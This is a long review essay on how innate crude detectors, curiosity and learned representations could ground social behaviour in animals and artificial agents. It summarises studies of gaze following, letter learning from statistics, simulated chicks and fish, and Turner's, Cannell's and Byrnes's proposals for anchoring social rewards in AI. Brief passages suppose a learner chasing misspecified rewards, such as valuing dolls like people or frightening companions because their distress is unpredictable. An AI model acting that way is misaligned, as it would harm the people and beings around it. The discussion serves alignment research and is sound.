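The children treated late were 60 milliseconds faster when the balloon matched a head turn, but effectively no faster (1.5 milliseconds) when it matched an eye turn. Eleven Israeli children who had surgery within months of birth followed both head and eye turns; they were 30 milliseconds faster when the balloon matched the head and 40 when it matched the eyes. Forty-six children with normal sight also followed both, even though the experimenters blurred their pictures. Poor sight alone does not explain why the children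 treated late didn't follow eye turns, because the test included only those who could usually tell that the eyes had moved.

Zohary and colleagues then blurred videos of people moving objects to simulate the children's sight before surgery. Even at the strongest blur, more than 60 per cent of the mover events the program detected were real contacts between a hand and an object. A network trained on these events learned to judge gaze from the head about as well as people do. The children could therefore have learned to follow heads before their operations, when they could not see people's eyes. Three children whom the team tested before surgery followed head turns strongly and eye turns hardly at all, which fits this explanation.

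The children did not learn to follow eyes even once they could see them. The teaching mechanism may work only early in life, or it may still be available but go unused because heads usually point the same way as eyes and these children looked at eyes less than other children did. Zohary and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. A turning head also moves more of the picture than turning eyes do, so the children may partly have been responding to movement.

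Research on babies of blind parents gives the account some further support. Zohary and colleagues cite findings that these babies look less at an adult's eyes and at the object the adult is looking at. A blind parent's eyes do not usually point at what the parent's hands are touching, so the baby would learn little about eyes from mover events.

A smaller experiment in India suggests that people can still learn to follow the direction of someone's head late in childhood or afterwards. In *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following*, Rubio-Fernandez, Shukla and colleagues (2022) showed people a man looking at one of four objects and asked which one he was naming in a foreign language. Five of the participants, aged 7 to 20, had had cataract surgery a month earlier. With still photographs, these five chose correctly in 26 of 80 trials, when guessing would have given about 20. They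 did better with videos of the man turning his head, and the improvement lasted when they went back to still photographs.

So within one session, they learned to use a subtler cue from an obvious movement, much as the program learns to read a face from mover events. Their difficulty with the first photographs also suggests they had not learned to read a still head before surgery, but several of them had even poorer sight than Zohary's children. The experiment did not test whether they could learn to follow eyes.

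### Why imperfect labels can be enough

About a third of the labels from mover events were wrong, but the program still learned from them. A made-up example shows how this can happen.

Suppose people are present in 10 per cent of a baby's waking moments, and an inborn detector fires in 60 per cent of those moments and 5 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 waking moments, it will fire 60 times when somebody is there and 45 times when nobody is, so only 57 per cent of its firings will be correct.

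Suppose a second system learns to predict, from everything else the baby perceives, whether the detector will fire. Its best prediction for each kind of moment is the detector's average firing rate, which is 0.60 with people and 0.05 without. The system can learn these rates without being told which firings were mistakes. After n moments of one kind, its estimate will typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. After 100 moments of each kind, its estimates will be about 0.60 ± 0.05 and 0.05 ± 0.02, which are easy to tell apart. It can then recognise people even in the 40 per cent of moments when the detector misses them.

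This works only if the system can perceive some difference between people and everything else, such as how they sound or move.

But suppose the detector also fires 60 per cent of the time when a doll is in view. The second system may easily tell dolls from people, but it will predict the same rate of firing for both. If that prediction determines what the learner values, the learner will value dolls as much as people. More experience averages out random errors, but it won't correct this systematic one and will only make the learner more certain.

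Ullman and colleagues predict that animals make systematic errors of this kind. They expect that if a young monkey regularly saw a mechanical device move objects, parts of its brain that respond to hands would come to respond to the device too. A baby who saw enough of the device should come to expect it to behave like a hand.

A learner can avoid some mistakes by relying on the crude signal only at first. Zohary and colleagues point out that once a child can recognise hands, seeing a hand touch an object is a more accurate guide to gaze than a mover event. They suggest it may therefore help if the early signal shuts down, as newborns' preference for following faces seems to. Shutting down the detector would prevent new mistakes, but a learner that already valued dolls might keep valuing them.

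### Reading letters without labels

A built-in hint can also omit what a thing looks like. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) use the example of a beaver that people raised indoors from infancy. Nobody had taught it to build, and it had no branches or mud, but it made a kind of dam out of household items. An instinct tied to the sight of branches would not have led it to do this. Pickett and colleagues ask how a designer could build in a response to a concept without knowing how the learner will represent it, a problem that also arises with a mother's face.

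They tested a simplified version with letters. Their program received about two million pictures of handwritten letters, in an order that spelled out text from English Wikipedia without spaces or punctuation. They scrambled the positions of the pixels so that the program could not use built-in knowledge of shapes. They did not label the pictures or indicate which ones showed the same letter. The program's only information about English was a fixed table of how often each letter follows any given letter. After a t, for example, the chance of an h is about 14 per cent.

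Sorting the pictures by appearance would not have been enough, because a handwritten *a* can look more like an *o* than one style of *z* looks like another. When Pickett and colleagues sorted the pictures into 26 groups by appearance and matched the groups to letters in the most favourable way, only 29 per cent of the pictures were in the right group. Knowing how common each letter is did not help much either, since *l* and *h* are almost equally common in English. Programs that had only this information identified under 5 per cent of letters, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing.

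Pairs of letters contain more information. The program uses a small network, called the encoder, to turn each picture into 26 probabilities, one for each letter. It combines the probabilities for one picture with the table to predict what the next letter should be. It then compares this prediction with the encoder's probabilities for the next picture. Training adjusts the encoder so that the prediction matches the picture that actually came next better than it matches the others. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is:

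L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ)

B is the number of pictures compared, eᵢⱼ is the encoder's probability that picture i shows letter j, and dᵢⱼ is the probability predicted from the picture before it. The loss falls when the two probabilities are high for the same letter. Dividing by the total probability that the encoder gives that letter across all the pictures keeps the loss high if the encoder labels every picture with the same letter, because the prediction would then match every picture equally well.

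Training still usually got stuck. Pickett and colleagues think this is because training amounts to searching for one correct assignment of letters among a vast number, and small changes to a wrong assignment often make it worse. They trained 64 encoders from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, a choice that required no labels. An animal develops only once, so a brain that used this method would need a better way of searching.

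The best encoder trained without labels identified 82 per cent of letters in new pictures, as did the same network trained with labels.

Pickett and colleagues then added a fixed detector for the word "fnord", which comes from a series of novels whose characters have an innate fear of it. The detector combines the probabilities that five pictures in a row show f, n, o, r and d. It was more than 99 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Average accuracy was also 99 per cent for 2,000 other trigger words, including random strings that never appeared in the training text. But Pickett and colleagues set the detector's threshold using how often the trigger would appear in the test, which gave it a second hint.

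In a harder version, photographs of objects stood for the letters, with apples for a, beds for f and so on. The program identified 23 per cent of the photographs, compared with 33 per cent for the same network trained with labels. The program still detected "fnord" with 85 per cent accuracy, because it could combine weak evidence from five pictures.

*Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics* (2017) had already proposed training a classifier without labels from the statistics of its expected output sequences. Pickett and colleagues applied the idea to innate responses, but only under favourable conditions. Their table came from the same source as the text the program read, and they did not test it on other kinds of English.

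The table would also grow with the square of the number of concepts. It needs 676 entries for 26 letters, but would need about 900 million for 30,000 words. Genes could plausibly hold such a table only for a small set of concepts.

### Appearance and relations

A face template is a hint about appearance. It works as soon as the animal opens its eyes, but it is useless to someone born blind. The mover rule also depends on sight, although it doesn't specify what a hand looks like. The letter table is a hint about relations, and should work for sounds as well as pictures if the same letters still follow one another. However, a learner needs a great deal of experience and a difficult search before it can use a hint about relations.

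Other researchers have matched concepts using relations that do not involve order. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. Both kinds represent a cat as closer to a dog than to an aeroplane. The researchers searched for the pairing of image categories with words that best preserved these distances. They found matches better than chance for many sets of categories, but success depended heavily on which categories they used. The search is hard because 30 categories can be paired with 30 words in more than 10³² ways.

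Combining several networks makes this kind of matching more reliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of image networks with three text networks, using photographs and captions that did not belong together. Matching one image network to one text network at a time failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but no attempts failed when they first pooled all the image networks and all the text networks. Average accuracy at naming pictures across ten tests rose from 10.9 to 19.6 per cent. Each network probably distorts the relations in its own way, so pooling several would average out some of these distortions, as with the random errors of a crude detector.

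In one comparison, adding some correctly captioned photographs reduced the errors further. This suggests how the two kinds of hint could work together in an animal. A crude detector could tie one or two concepts to the world, and built-in knowledge of relations could then help identify other concepts.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that relations match across pictures and text because both reflect the same world, so things that occur together in experience also tend to occur together in writing. An inborn hint about relations would need a similarly stable pattern that held in every generation. For example, mothers' faces differ, but a baby's mother has usually been the one who comes when it cries, warms it and feeds it. The experiments with chicks and newborns tested responses to particular patterns, so they don't show whether animals have built-in knowledge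 of relations.

### Recognition without reward

Neither program gives its learner a social reward. Ullman and colleagues' program can find a hand and estimate where a person is looking, but nothing in it favors people over tables. In Deák and colleagues' account of gaze following, the baby does get a reward, but it comes from seeing an object in someone's hands. The mother's face is useful because it helps the baby find such objects.

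Pickett and colleagues suggest that a designer could attach a reward to the "fnord" detector, or reward a robot for picking up rubbish once it had learned what rubbish was, but they did not try either. They also ask whether the human drive for social acceptance grows out of hunger, perhaps because babies notice that certain social cues come before food, or is as innate as imprinting. Their experiment makes the second possibility more plausible, because it shows that a fixed response can attach to a concept the learner has not yet learned to represent.

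Both programs learned from whatever their designers showed them and could not change what they saw next. If such hints were used as social rewards, a learner acting to obtain those rewards could seek out things that set off its detector by mistake. For example, if dolls are easier to find than people and never walk away, the learner might end up spending most of its time with dolls.

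## Artificial learners with no built-in template

The programs that learned to recognise hands and letters each started with a hint about what to learn, but young animals may not need even a hint. In a nest or a small tank, companions move about while almost everything else stays still, so a learner interested in whatever it can't predict would spend a lot of time with them. If it also came to recognise its companions and stay near them, it would not need an innate template.

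### Curiosity as the reward

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, tested this idea with simulated animals. Ten agents with bodies like newborn birds shared a bare white room. Each saw the room as a 96-by-96-pixel image from a camera on its head, and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still. Nothing in an agent's program referred to other agents.

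Each agent had two neural networks. One, the world model, learned to predict what the agent would see next, and the other, the actor network, chose its movements. The world model has three parts. An encoder reduces the picture at time t to a short list of features, xₜ. An inverse model uses the features of two successive pictures to work out which movement, aₜ, the agent made between them. A forward model uses xₜ and aₜ to predict the next features, xₜ₊₁. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce

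(1 − α)L₁ + αL₂

where L₁ measures the inverse model's error, L₂ is the forward model's squared error, and α is 0.2. The inverse model encourages the encoder to keep features that reveal how the agent has moved. In a bare room, companions are among the few things that could do this.

The agent's reward at each step is the forward model's error multiplied by 0.1, minus a penalty of 0.001 for a step forwards or 0.01 for a step backwards. The actor network learns to choose the movements that bring the most reward over time, so it favours those that produce the errors the forward model is learning to eliminate. Walls soon become predictable, but companions choose their own movements and change their behaviour as they learn.

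To measure grouping, Lee and colleagues divided the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. A score of 1 means no grouping, and a score near 0 means a tight cluster. Early in training the agents spread out, but after 1,000 rounds of 1,000 steps each, their score was 0.22. The agents still grouped when the experimenters changed the lighting, which altered how their companions looked.

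Grouping depended on experience with other agents. In a more realistic setting, a fenced field with trees and mountains, agents raised together scored 0.40. Agents raised alone scored 1.19 when they met, about the same as agents that moved at random. Grouping also disappeared when the team cut the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength, but it developed in both small and large networks.

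The same design produced a form of imprinting. Lee and colleagues raised each agent alone with one randomly moving object, then let the agent choose between that object and one of a different colour or shape. The agents spent more time near the familiar object, whichever object they had been raised with.

### Why learning has to stop

Agents that seek the unpredictable come to prefer the familiar only because learning is stopped by the experimenters, who reduce the learning rate to zero during training and keep the networks fixed during the test. By then the actor network has learned to approach companions, and it continues to do so. Lee and colleagues argue that if learning continued, the agents would keep looking for new things to predict. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, add that such agents would probably not come to prefer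 their own group.

Imprinting in animals also has an early window. Justin Wood, whose laboratory ran these simulations, said on the podcast Brain Inspired that such windows are "almost non-existent" in machine learning.

But a learner that stops learning completely is a poor model of real social learning. Chicks that have spent three days with one hen can still come to prefer another. Harvard MCB's *How Experience Shapes the Social Brain* describes zebrafish larvae that quickly adjust their social preferences to how crowded their recent groups were. Those experiences have lasting effects, but the fish evidently keep learning about company after they first meet it.

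### Chicks and machines in matching chambers

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first of these studies to compare simulated birds with real ones. The real birds were chicks from an experiment Wood published in 2013. Wood had hatched the chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees every six seconds. Pak and colleagues copied the chambers in a video game engine and raised 312 agents in them, using three versions of the curiosity reward.

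In the first test, one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank. The chicks spent 88 per cent of their time near the object, and every chick preferred it. The agents averaged 59 per cent, and only 37 per cent of them imprinted. Agents whose reward was based on predicting the next picture did best, at 67 per cent, while those with another version of the reward were exactly at chance.

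The second, harder test showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, beside an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object appeared from the angle used in training, so on most trials it was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the learner had seen before. Even so, 87 per cent of chicks recognised the familiar object. Only 5 per cent of agents did, and 21 per cent of agents favoured the unfamiliar one.

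Pak and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from how the agents remember, decide and act rather than from their vision, because similar visual networks trained separately on the same scenes can learn to recognise the objects from new angles. The gap isn't evidence for a face template, since the objects were not faces or hens.

Curiosity has trouble explaining the chicks' attachment, though. An object that repeats the same movement every six seconds soon becomes easy to predict, yet every chick stayed attached to it. Chicks can also imprint on objects that never move. Prediction error might attract a chick to an object at first, but something else seems to keep the chick attached.

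Chicks also seem to start with expectations that experience does not easily change. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that newborn chicks have a built-in bias towards treating things as lasting objects, which makes it harder for them to learn about unnatural events that violate it. A learner shaped only by its surroundings should have learned about those events. The finding concerns objects rather than companions, but it weakens the general argument that generic learning is enough for a newborn.

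### Artificial fish

The curiosity account seems to fit fish better, because much of their social behaviour depends on who they grow up with. McGraw and colleagues raised four blue and four orange artificial fish in separate groups, then let each fish choose between a blue shoal and an orange one. On average, the fish spent 86 per cent of their time near the colour they had grown up with. All eight had the same learning rules, but five spent more than 90 per cent of their time there and the other three only 55 to 63 per cent.

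A later, larger study, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024), compared artificial fish with two published experiments on zebrafish. In one experiment, young zebrafish began turning towards each other at about a week old and did so more strongly over the next two weeks. The team trained 20 artificial fish and saved their networks at 20 points, one for each day of the real data. Pairs of artificial fish also drew closer together as training went on, with all four versions of the curiosity reward tested. The team chose how to match training to days, so the comparison tests whether grouping develops gradually, not how fast.

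A simple rule describes most of the real fish's turning. If a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

P = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2

The fish behave as if they head for a randomly chosen companion a fraction p of the time and otherwise turn left or right at random. In zebrafish, p rises from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days, and reaches 0.54 in adults. By the end of training, p was at least as high in the artificial fish as in adult zebrafish.

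The real and artificial fish followed slightly different rules. When the other side was empty, real fish turned towards three companions no more often than towards one, as the formula predicts, but artificial fish turned more often towards three. The artificial fish also tended to swim in front of or behind each other, while the real fish swam side by side as well. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both kinds of fish were keeping their companions in view. A zebrafish has an eye on each side of its head, while the artificial fish had a single camera at the front.

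The other experiment on real fish showed that zebrafish prefer the colouring of the fish they grew up with, whatever their own colouring. Real fish spent about 62 per cent of their time near the familiar kind, while most artificial fish spent almost all of theirs there, perhaps because they had no hunger or other needs to draw them away. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference for either colour.

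A learner attracted to unpredictable things could easily attach to the wrong one, such as waterweed swaying in a current. McGraw and colleagues partly addressed this by training fish in a virtual ocean with drifting particles and rippling light, and the fish still grouped. A harder test would include something that moved as unpredictably as a fish and was just as easy to see.

Studies of real fish offer some support for the role of experience. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Identify Brain Circuits Tied to the Behavior of Schooling Fish*, glassfish that had not grown up in groups schooled very poorly, and their brains processed the sight of other fish in an immature way. But Neuroscience News' *A Brain Network for Social Attraction* describes a specialised pathway from the retina deep into the brain that lets young zebrafish detect and approach their own kind. This pathway could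 have been shaped by generic learning, or it could be the kind of built-in detector that the simulations leave out.

Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* describes a virtual zebrafish that acts like a real one. The team that built it, which includes Nayebi, was inspired by the way animals explore without instructions. A good model of exploration would make curiosity more plausible as a motive in fish, but would not show that curiosity is what makes them social.

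### Face units without faces

Networks that only process pictures provide another argument against templates. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave the image-recognition network AlexNet random connection strengths and did not train it. They showed it 200 pictures from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category (p < 0.001).

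In 100 networks with random filters, the last layer examined had an average of 250 face-selective units out of 43,264. Chance would produce a few dozen at most. These units also responded to new sets of faces, and responded less to scrambled or upside-down faces. Very few appeared in the first two layers. Several layers of random filtering seem to produce responses so varied that some happen to be selective for faces.

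Baek and colleagues found that untrained networks also have units selective for 39 of 1,000 object categories, including the gazania, a kind of daisy. In one analysis, 772 units were selective for horns and 465 for faces. Categories with a simple, distinctive shape tended to have more selective units, which may explain why the networks have units for both faces and some flowers.

A template can guide social learning only if its output acts on attention, learning or reward. The units that respond to faces in a random network differ from one network to the next, and finding them requires pictures of faces. Genes therefore could not connect a reward to them in advance, so these units are not detectors in the sense that matters for social learning.

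Baek and colleagues got the untrained network to detect faces by training a classifier on its responses to 80 labelled pictures, 40 of them faces. The classifier also worked when it used only units selective for things other than faces. The labels therefore provided the information about which pictures were faces that an animal would have to get from a template.

Random wiring might explain some of the face-selective neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. But it can't by itself explain why chicks in general approach face-like patterns, because that requires the neurons to be connected to behaviour in much the same way in every chick.

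When Baek and colleagues trained the network on photographs that excluded recognisable faces, its face units became less selective, a result that recalls the monkeys raised without seeing faces. Adding a labelled category of faces made the units more selective, although there were fewer of them than before training. Training on a standard set of photographs, which contained faces but had no category for them, also reduced selectivity, so having faces in the pictures was not enough to preserve it when the network was learning to name other things.

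In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues started with five networks that had learned to recognise objects. They kept everything fixed except the final layer, which they trained on about 12,900 pictures of faces and 12,700 of objects. All five networks could then tell faces from objects with more than 97 per cent accuracy.

The networks also made some human-like mistakes. They classified 13 to 20 per cent of photographs of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of ordinary objects. They were also 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to recognise a face when it was upside down. Animal faces in the original training pictures might have influenced these results, so the team trained new networks on pictures with no people or animals. Three of the five still mistook face-like objects for faces significantly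 more often than ordinary objects, but these networks also classified 24 to 41 per cent of the ordinary objects as faces.

These results support Morton and Johnson's view that Conlern could be a general learner, since features useful for recognising objects are evidently a good basis for recognising faces. But the final layer learned from thousands of labelled faces, and an animal has no such labels. Something like a template would have to supply them, or another reward, such as food or play, would have to make faces worth learning about.

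### Before the first companion

A successful simulation shows that a mechanism could produce a behaviour, but animals may use a different one. McGraw and colleagues partly accept this, writing that they have shown curiosity and learning from reward to be sufficient but not necessary for social behaviour. They nevertheless infer that specialised social mechanisms would not have needed to evolve. Such mechanisms might have evolved anyway, particularly if they worked sooner or more reliably than general learning.

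The two accounts make different predictions about an animal that has never met a companion. Simulated animals raised alone take no particular interest in others, and an untrained agent moves at random, but inexperienced chicks already prefer heads and face-like patterns. Curiosity does not explain this preference, because a face-like pattern and the same pattern with its features rearranged are equally new to a chick that has seen neither.

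Curiosity also does not easily explain why chicks that have mistakenly imprinted on a red box shift towards a hen when they meet one. An agent that had stopped learning would have no reason to shift. The hen may well be the most unpredictable thing near the nest, which could help a chick attach to her, but chicks also have a built-in template to guide them.

That guidance can come from several weak biases instead of one precise template. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which such inborn biases together help an inexperienced animal choose well. A chick with weak preferences for faces, lifelike movement and red might need little more than general learning to make good choices.

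Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by raising chicks with a model hen that repeats one simple movement and an equally bright and active box that moves unpredictably. The chicks should choose the box if they attach mainly through curiosity, and increasingly choose the hen if the inborn preference for a head matters more.

### Company without concern

Even if curiosity fully explained why animals group, it would not explain why they care about each other. All the tests of artificial animals measured where an agent went. The simulated companions could not be hungry or hurt, so they had no welfare for an agent to care about.

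Adding hunger and pain to the simulation would not be enough, because the reward depends only on how hard a companion is to predict. A companion thrashing in pain might be more rewarding than one resting comfortably. An agent that learned to frighten its companions would have a reason to keep doing it.

Once training ends, the agent no longer receives the curiosity reward and can no longer learn. It still approaches its companions out of habit, but if its usual way of reaching them stopped working, it could not discover a new one. A chick's attachment is more than a habit, since a chick will learn a task just to see the object it has imprinted on. But a chick may want its mother nearby without caring about her welfare.

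An experimenter could test for concern by trapping a simulated companion and letting the agent open a gate to food that only the companion could reach. Once through the gate, the companion would be out of the agent's sight. An agent that only wanted company would keep the gate shut, while one that cared about its companion would open it.

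## Proposals for anchoring social rewards in AI with crude detectors

An agent driven only by curiosity can learn to seek company without caring what happens to its companions. A designer who wants the agent to care about them must attach a reward to what the agent knows about other individuals, but the agent has not learned any of this when the designer writes the reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes face the same limitation as AI engineers. If engineers want an AI system to value trees, the system will probably learn a concept of a tree, but nobody can write a program in advance that finds this concept in the trained network and counts the trees the system believes there are. Turner thinks genes likewise cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, because the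 concept of death does not form at a predictable place in the brain. Nor can they specify one that detects when people are thinking about their family or believe that someone has higher status.

Turner's argument allows for crude detectors, since he accepts that genes could connect the eye to a circuit that responds to cute faces by delivering a reward. He has also become less sure that genes cannot access learned concepts. In 2022 he gave a chance of under 4 per cent that evolution had found a way to check whether a person is thinking about other people. In 2024 he gave a 30 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He changed his mind because of gradient routing, a training method that can confine what a network learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network. If brains develop in a similar way, genes could attach a reward to the right region. Engineers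 could use the method deliberately, but they would still need to pick out the examples that concern people, which a crude detector might do.

Readers of Turner's post suggested other ways for genes to influence what people value. One cited research suggesting that people have no hard-wired fear of snakes and spiders, but that their visual system prioritizes such shapes, which makes people more likely to become afraid of them. Another noted that organisms without brains already have control systems for seeking food and avoiding danger. In this reader's account, the learning parts of the brain receive the state of these older systems as feelings in the body. Genes then only need to specify that hunger should be low, and the brain learns which things are food. Turner thought this sounded right, but did not see how it would make love for one's family easier to specify.

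### A crude detector that finds its own replacement

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, commented on Turner's post that evolution must have solved the problem many times, because every learning system had to work with older innate circuits. He calls the solution proxy matching, and describes it more fully in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simple innate circuit in an older part of the brain responds to roughly the same things as a representation that the newer, learning part will usually develop. Once that representation begins to form, the two tend to be active at the same time, and the brain uses this correlation to connect them. The learned representation keeps improving and gradually takes over the innate circuit's role.

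To make the match, the brain has to find the learned representation whose activity over time correlates best with the detector's. The detector can be poor as long as the right representation correlates with it better than any other does. Cannell describes a baby's face detector as little more than a detector for smiley faces. He thinks that this, perhaps with some other simple detectors, is enough to find the cortex's later representation of faces.

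Whether it is enough depends on what else the animal has learned to represent. If a hen hardly ever leaves the nest, a chick's representation of the nest will correlate with a hen detector almost as well as its representation of the hen does. The chick can tell them apart only if it sometimes sees one without the other.

Cannell's main example is imprinting. He suggests that a chick's innate circuit detects something large, close and moving that stays around, which in a normal nest is nearly always a parent. Once the chick has learned what its parents look like, it follows only them or a very good imitation. Before then, a person or a glider can activate the circuit, and the chick may attach to that instead.

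Cannell expects such failures wherever an animal's early surroundings differ too much from those of its ancestors. He finds similar failures in human sexual attraction. People respond to pictures and even to abstract humanoid shapes, as they would if crude detectors for body shape had helped determine what attracts them. Close relatives who grow up apart may be attracted to each other, because the innate mechanism that normally prevents this uses childhood familiarity as a sign of kinship.

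These examples are good evidence for crude detectors but poor evidence that a learned representation replaces them, because a detector that was never replaced would also respond to pictures. Chicks that have imprinted on a red box can still shift their preference to a hen, so the detector seems to keep working alongside the memory. This is useful to the chick, because an early mistake would be permanent if the memory completely replaced the detector.

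Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees with much of this. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he calls proxy matching "very much on the right track". But he and Cannell disagree about how much work remains. Byrnes expects human social instincts to involve around 30 innate reactions, and suspects that Cannell has about five in mind. He also thinks existing neuroscience mostly leaves the relevant questions open. Cannell expects neuroscience to help about as much as it has helped deep learning, and expects much of the remaining work to be testing and improving these mechanisms in simulated worlds.

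### How a child might learn to respond to her aunt

Byrnes set out his design in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and published a third version as a paper in May 2026. He divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits and supplies the innate rewards. It somehow has to respond to thoughts in the Learning Subsystem, even though those thoughts carry no labels.

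Byrnes uses a spider and a tyrannical boss called Zoe to explain the design, but the same steps should apply to a child whose aunt visits.

When a child's aunt walks in, innate detectors in the child's brainstem respond to her face, her walk and her voice. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. The flag does not identify the aunt, since it would be the same for a postman. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where many small groups of cells are involved in social behaviour. He suggests looking for it by finding the face detector, then studying each group of cells that receives signals from that detector.

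A circuit called a short-term predictor learns to predict the flag from whatever the child is thinking. The innate detectors provide its teaching signal. A simple learning rule of this kind is

Δw = η(y − p)x

where x is the activity of a learned representation, such as the child's representation of her aunt, and w is the strength of its connection to the predictor. The predictor's output is p, and y is 1 when a detector is active and 0 when none is. The learning rate, η, determines how much each error changes the connection. Because the child is thinking about her aunt while the detectors are active, that connection strengthens.

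The predictor's output can then switch on the flag by itself. Suppose that a few days later the child hears her aunt has broken an arm, and thinks about it in bed that night. The room is dark and silent, so no detector is active, but the thought of her aunt switches on the flag.

This works only if the child is thinking about her aunt when the connection changes. If she was daydreaming about dinosaurs when her aunt came in, the rule above would connect the flag to dinosaurs. Byrnes proposes that the detectors prevent this by making her turn her eyes and head towards her aunt. For a moment her cortex can only think about what is in front of her, so the aunt replaces the dinosaurs before much learning takes place. The aunt's hat may get a weak connection too, but Byrnes expects such accidental connections to fade when the same things turn up without a person.

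The Steering Subsystem also reduces the learning rate, η, to zero or nearly zero when the child is not attending to what she sees. Otherwise, when she lay in bed thinking about her aunt, no detector would be active, so each thought would count as a false alarm and weaken the connection until thinking about her aunt no longer had any effect. When η is zero, she can use the connection without changing it.

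So far the child's brain has registered that she is thinking about a person, but not how that person feels. Normally, her sense of her own feelings has to match the signals from her body. Byrnes proposes that the flag turns her attention away from those signals for a fraction of a second, so her concepts of feelings can fit the rest of her thoughts instead. Because she is thinking about her aunt, who has a broken arm, the concept of pain becomes active.

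Another predictor turns this concept into a signal that the Steering Subsystem can use. It learned only while the child was attending to her own body, so it learned to associate the concept of pain with actual pain. It now gives the same output, but because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the pain as someone else's. The predictor's learning rate is zero while the flag is on, so it keeps the association even though the child herself is not in pain.

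The child also needs to know how her aunt's visits affect *her*. If her aunt often scolds her, a predictor that works from the sight of her aunt will learn to make the child tense. The child can then be nervous even when her aunt is calm, because this predictor responds to how the visits usually go for the child, and only the predictor that works from concepts of feelings responds to how the aunt seems to feel.

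Byrnes calls the result a transient empathetic simulation, but thinks even this term may overstate what happens. The child only needs to have learned to associate her aunt's situation with a feeling, and doesn't have to imagine being her aunt. The mechanism applies only to feelings. A child can imagine that her aunt is looking at a saxophone, but the Steering Subsystem can't respond to that because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

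### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

The Steering Subsystem can now turn the aunt's apparent feelings into a reward for the child. Byrnes describes this step in words and diagrams, but a formula gives the main idea:

R = a × f × h

Here h is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem displeased, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The last factor, a, is the child's arousal at that moment, which reflects how important the encounter feels to the child.

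If the child regards her aunt as a friend, the aunt's pain makes R negative, so the child wants the pain to stop. Byrnes takes this as the source of compassion. If she regards her aunt as an enemy, the two negatives make R positive and she enjoys the pain, which gives rise to spite. The arousal factor explains why people may react more strongly to their boss's feelings than to a neighbour's, even if they like both.

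The formula is a simplification. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that friend and enemy are probably two groups of cells that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness, and that each has its own effects. He leaves open most of what determines f. It might depend partly on whether good things happen when the person is around, so an aunt who brings sweets would become more of a friend.

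The same circuit could produce a wish to be liked, without a separate drive. When the aunt turns to look at the child, the child's detectors respond strongly to the aunt's face and eyes, just when the aunt is thinking about the child. If the aunt smiles then, she is probably pleased with the child, not just in a good mood. After many such moments, the child learns to want her aunt to think well of her.

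People would then differ in how much they care about being liked and how much they care about others, depending on when the circuit is active. Someone who reacts weakly to people across the room but strongly to eye contact would mainly learn to want approval. Byrnes tentatively predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this. He also reports that his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolised him. The arousal factor would explain this, but so would many other theories.

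### How confident Byrnes is

Byrnes is less confident about each successive part of the design. He calls the innate detectors, the predictors and the division of the brain into two systems "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about forced attention and the reading of other people's feelings, though the latter is newer. He considers the circuits for compassion, spite and the wish to be liked much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

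The evidence from animals supports the existence of the detectors better than it supports their location. Chicks respond to face-like patterns they have never seen before, but in adult macaques the early response to faces in the superior colliculus depends on the visual cortex. Byrnes is not certain that the visual detectors are in the colliculus. He is confident that the detectors exist mainly because nearly all animals, from birth or without training, behave differently towards conspecifics, as in mating, fighting and parenting. That is a good reason to expect detectors of some kind, but it does not show that they all feed a single flag.

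Byrnes says that nobody has yet found the neurons for the friend-or-enemy flag. He cites an experiment in which rats released other rats from a trap only if the two were friendly. The compassion circuit would produce this behavior, but he offers a simpler explanation. Rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats may find that squeak innately rewarding.

In November 2025 Byrnes published two follow-ups that apply the circuit to everyday life. In *Social drives 1*, he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

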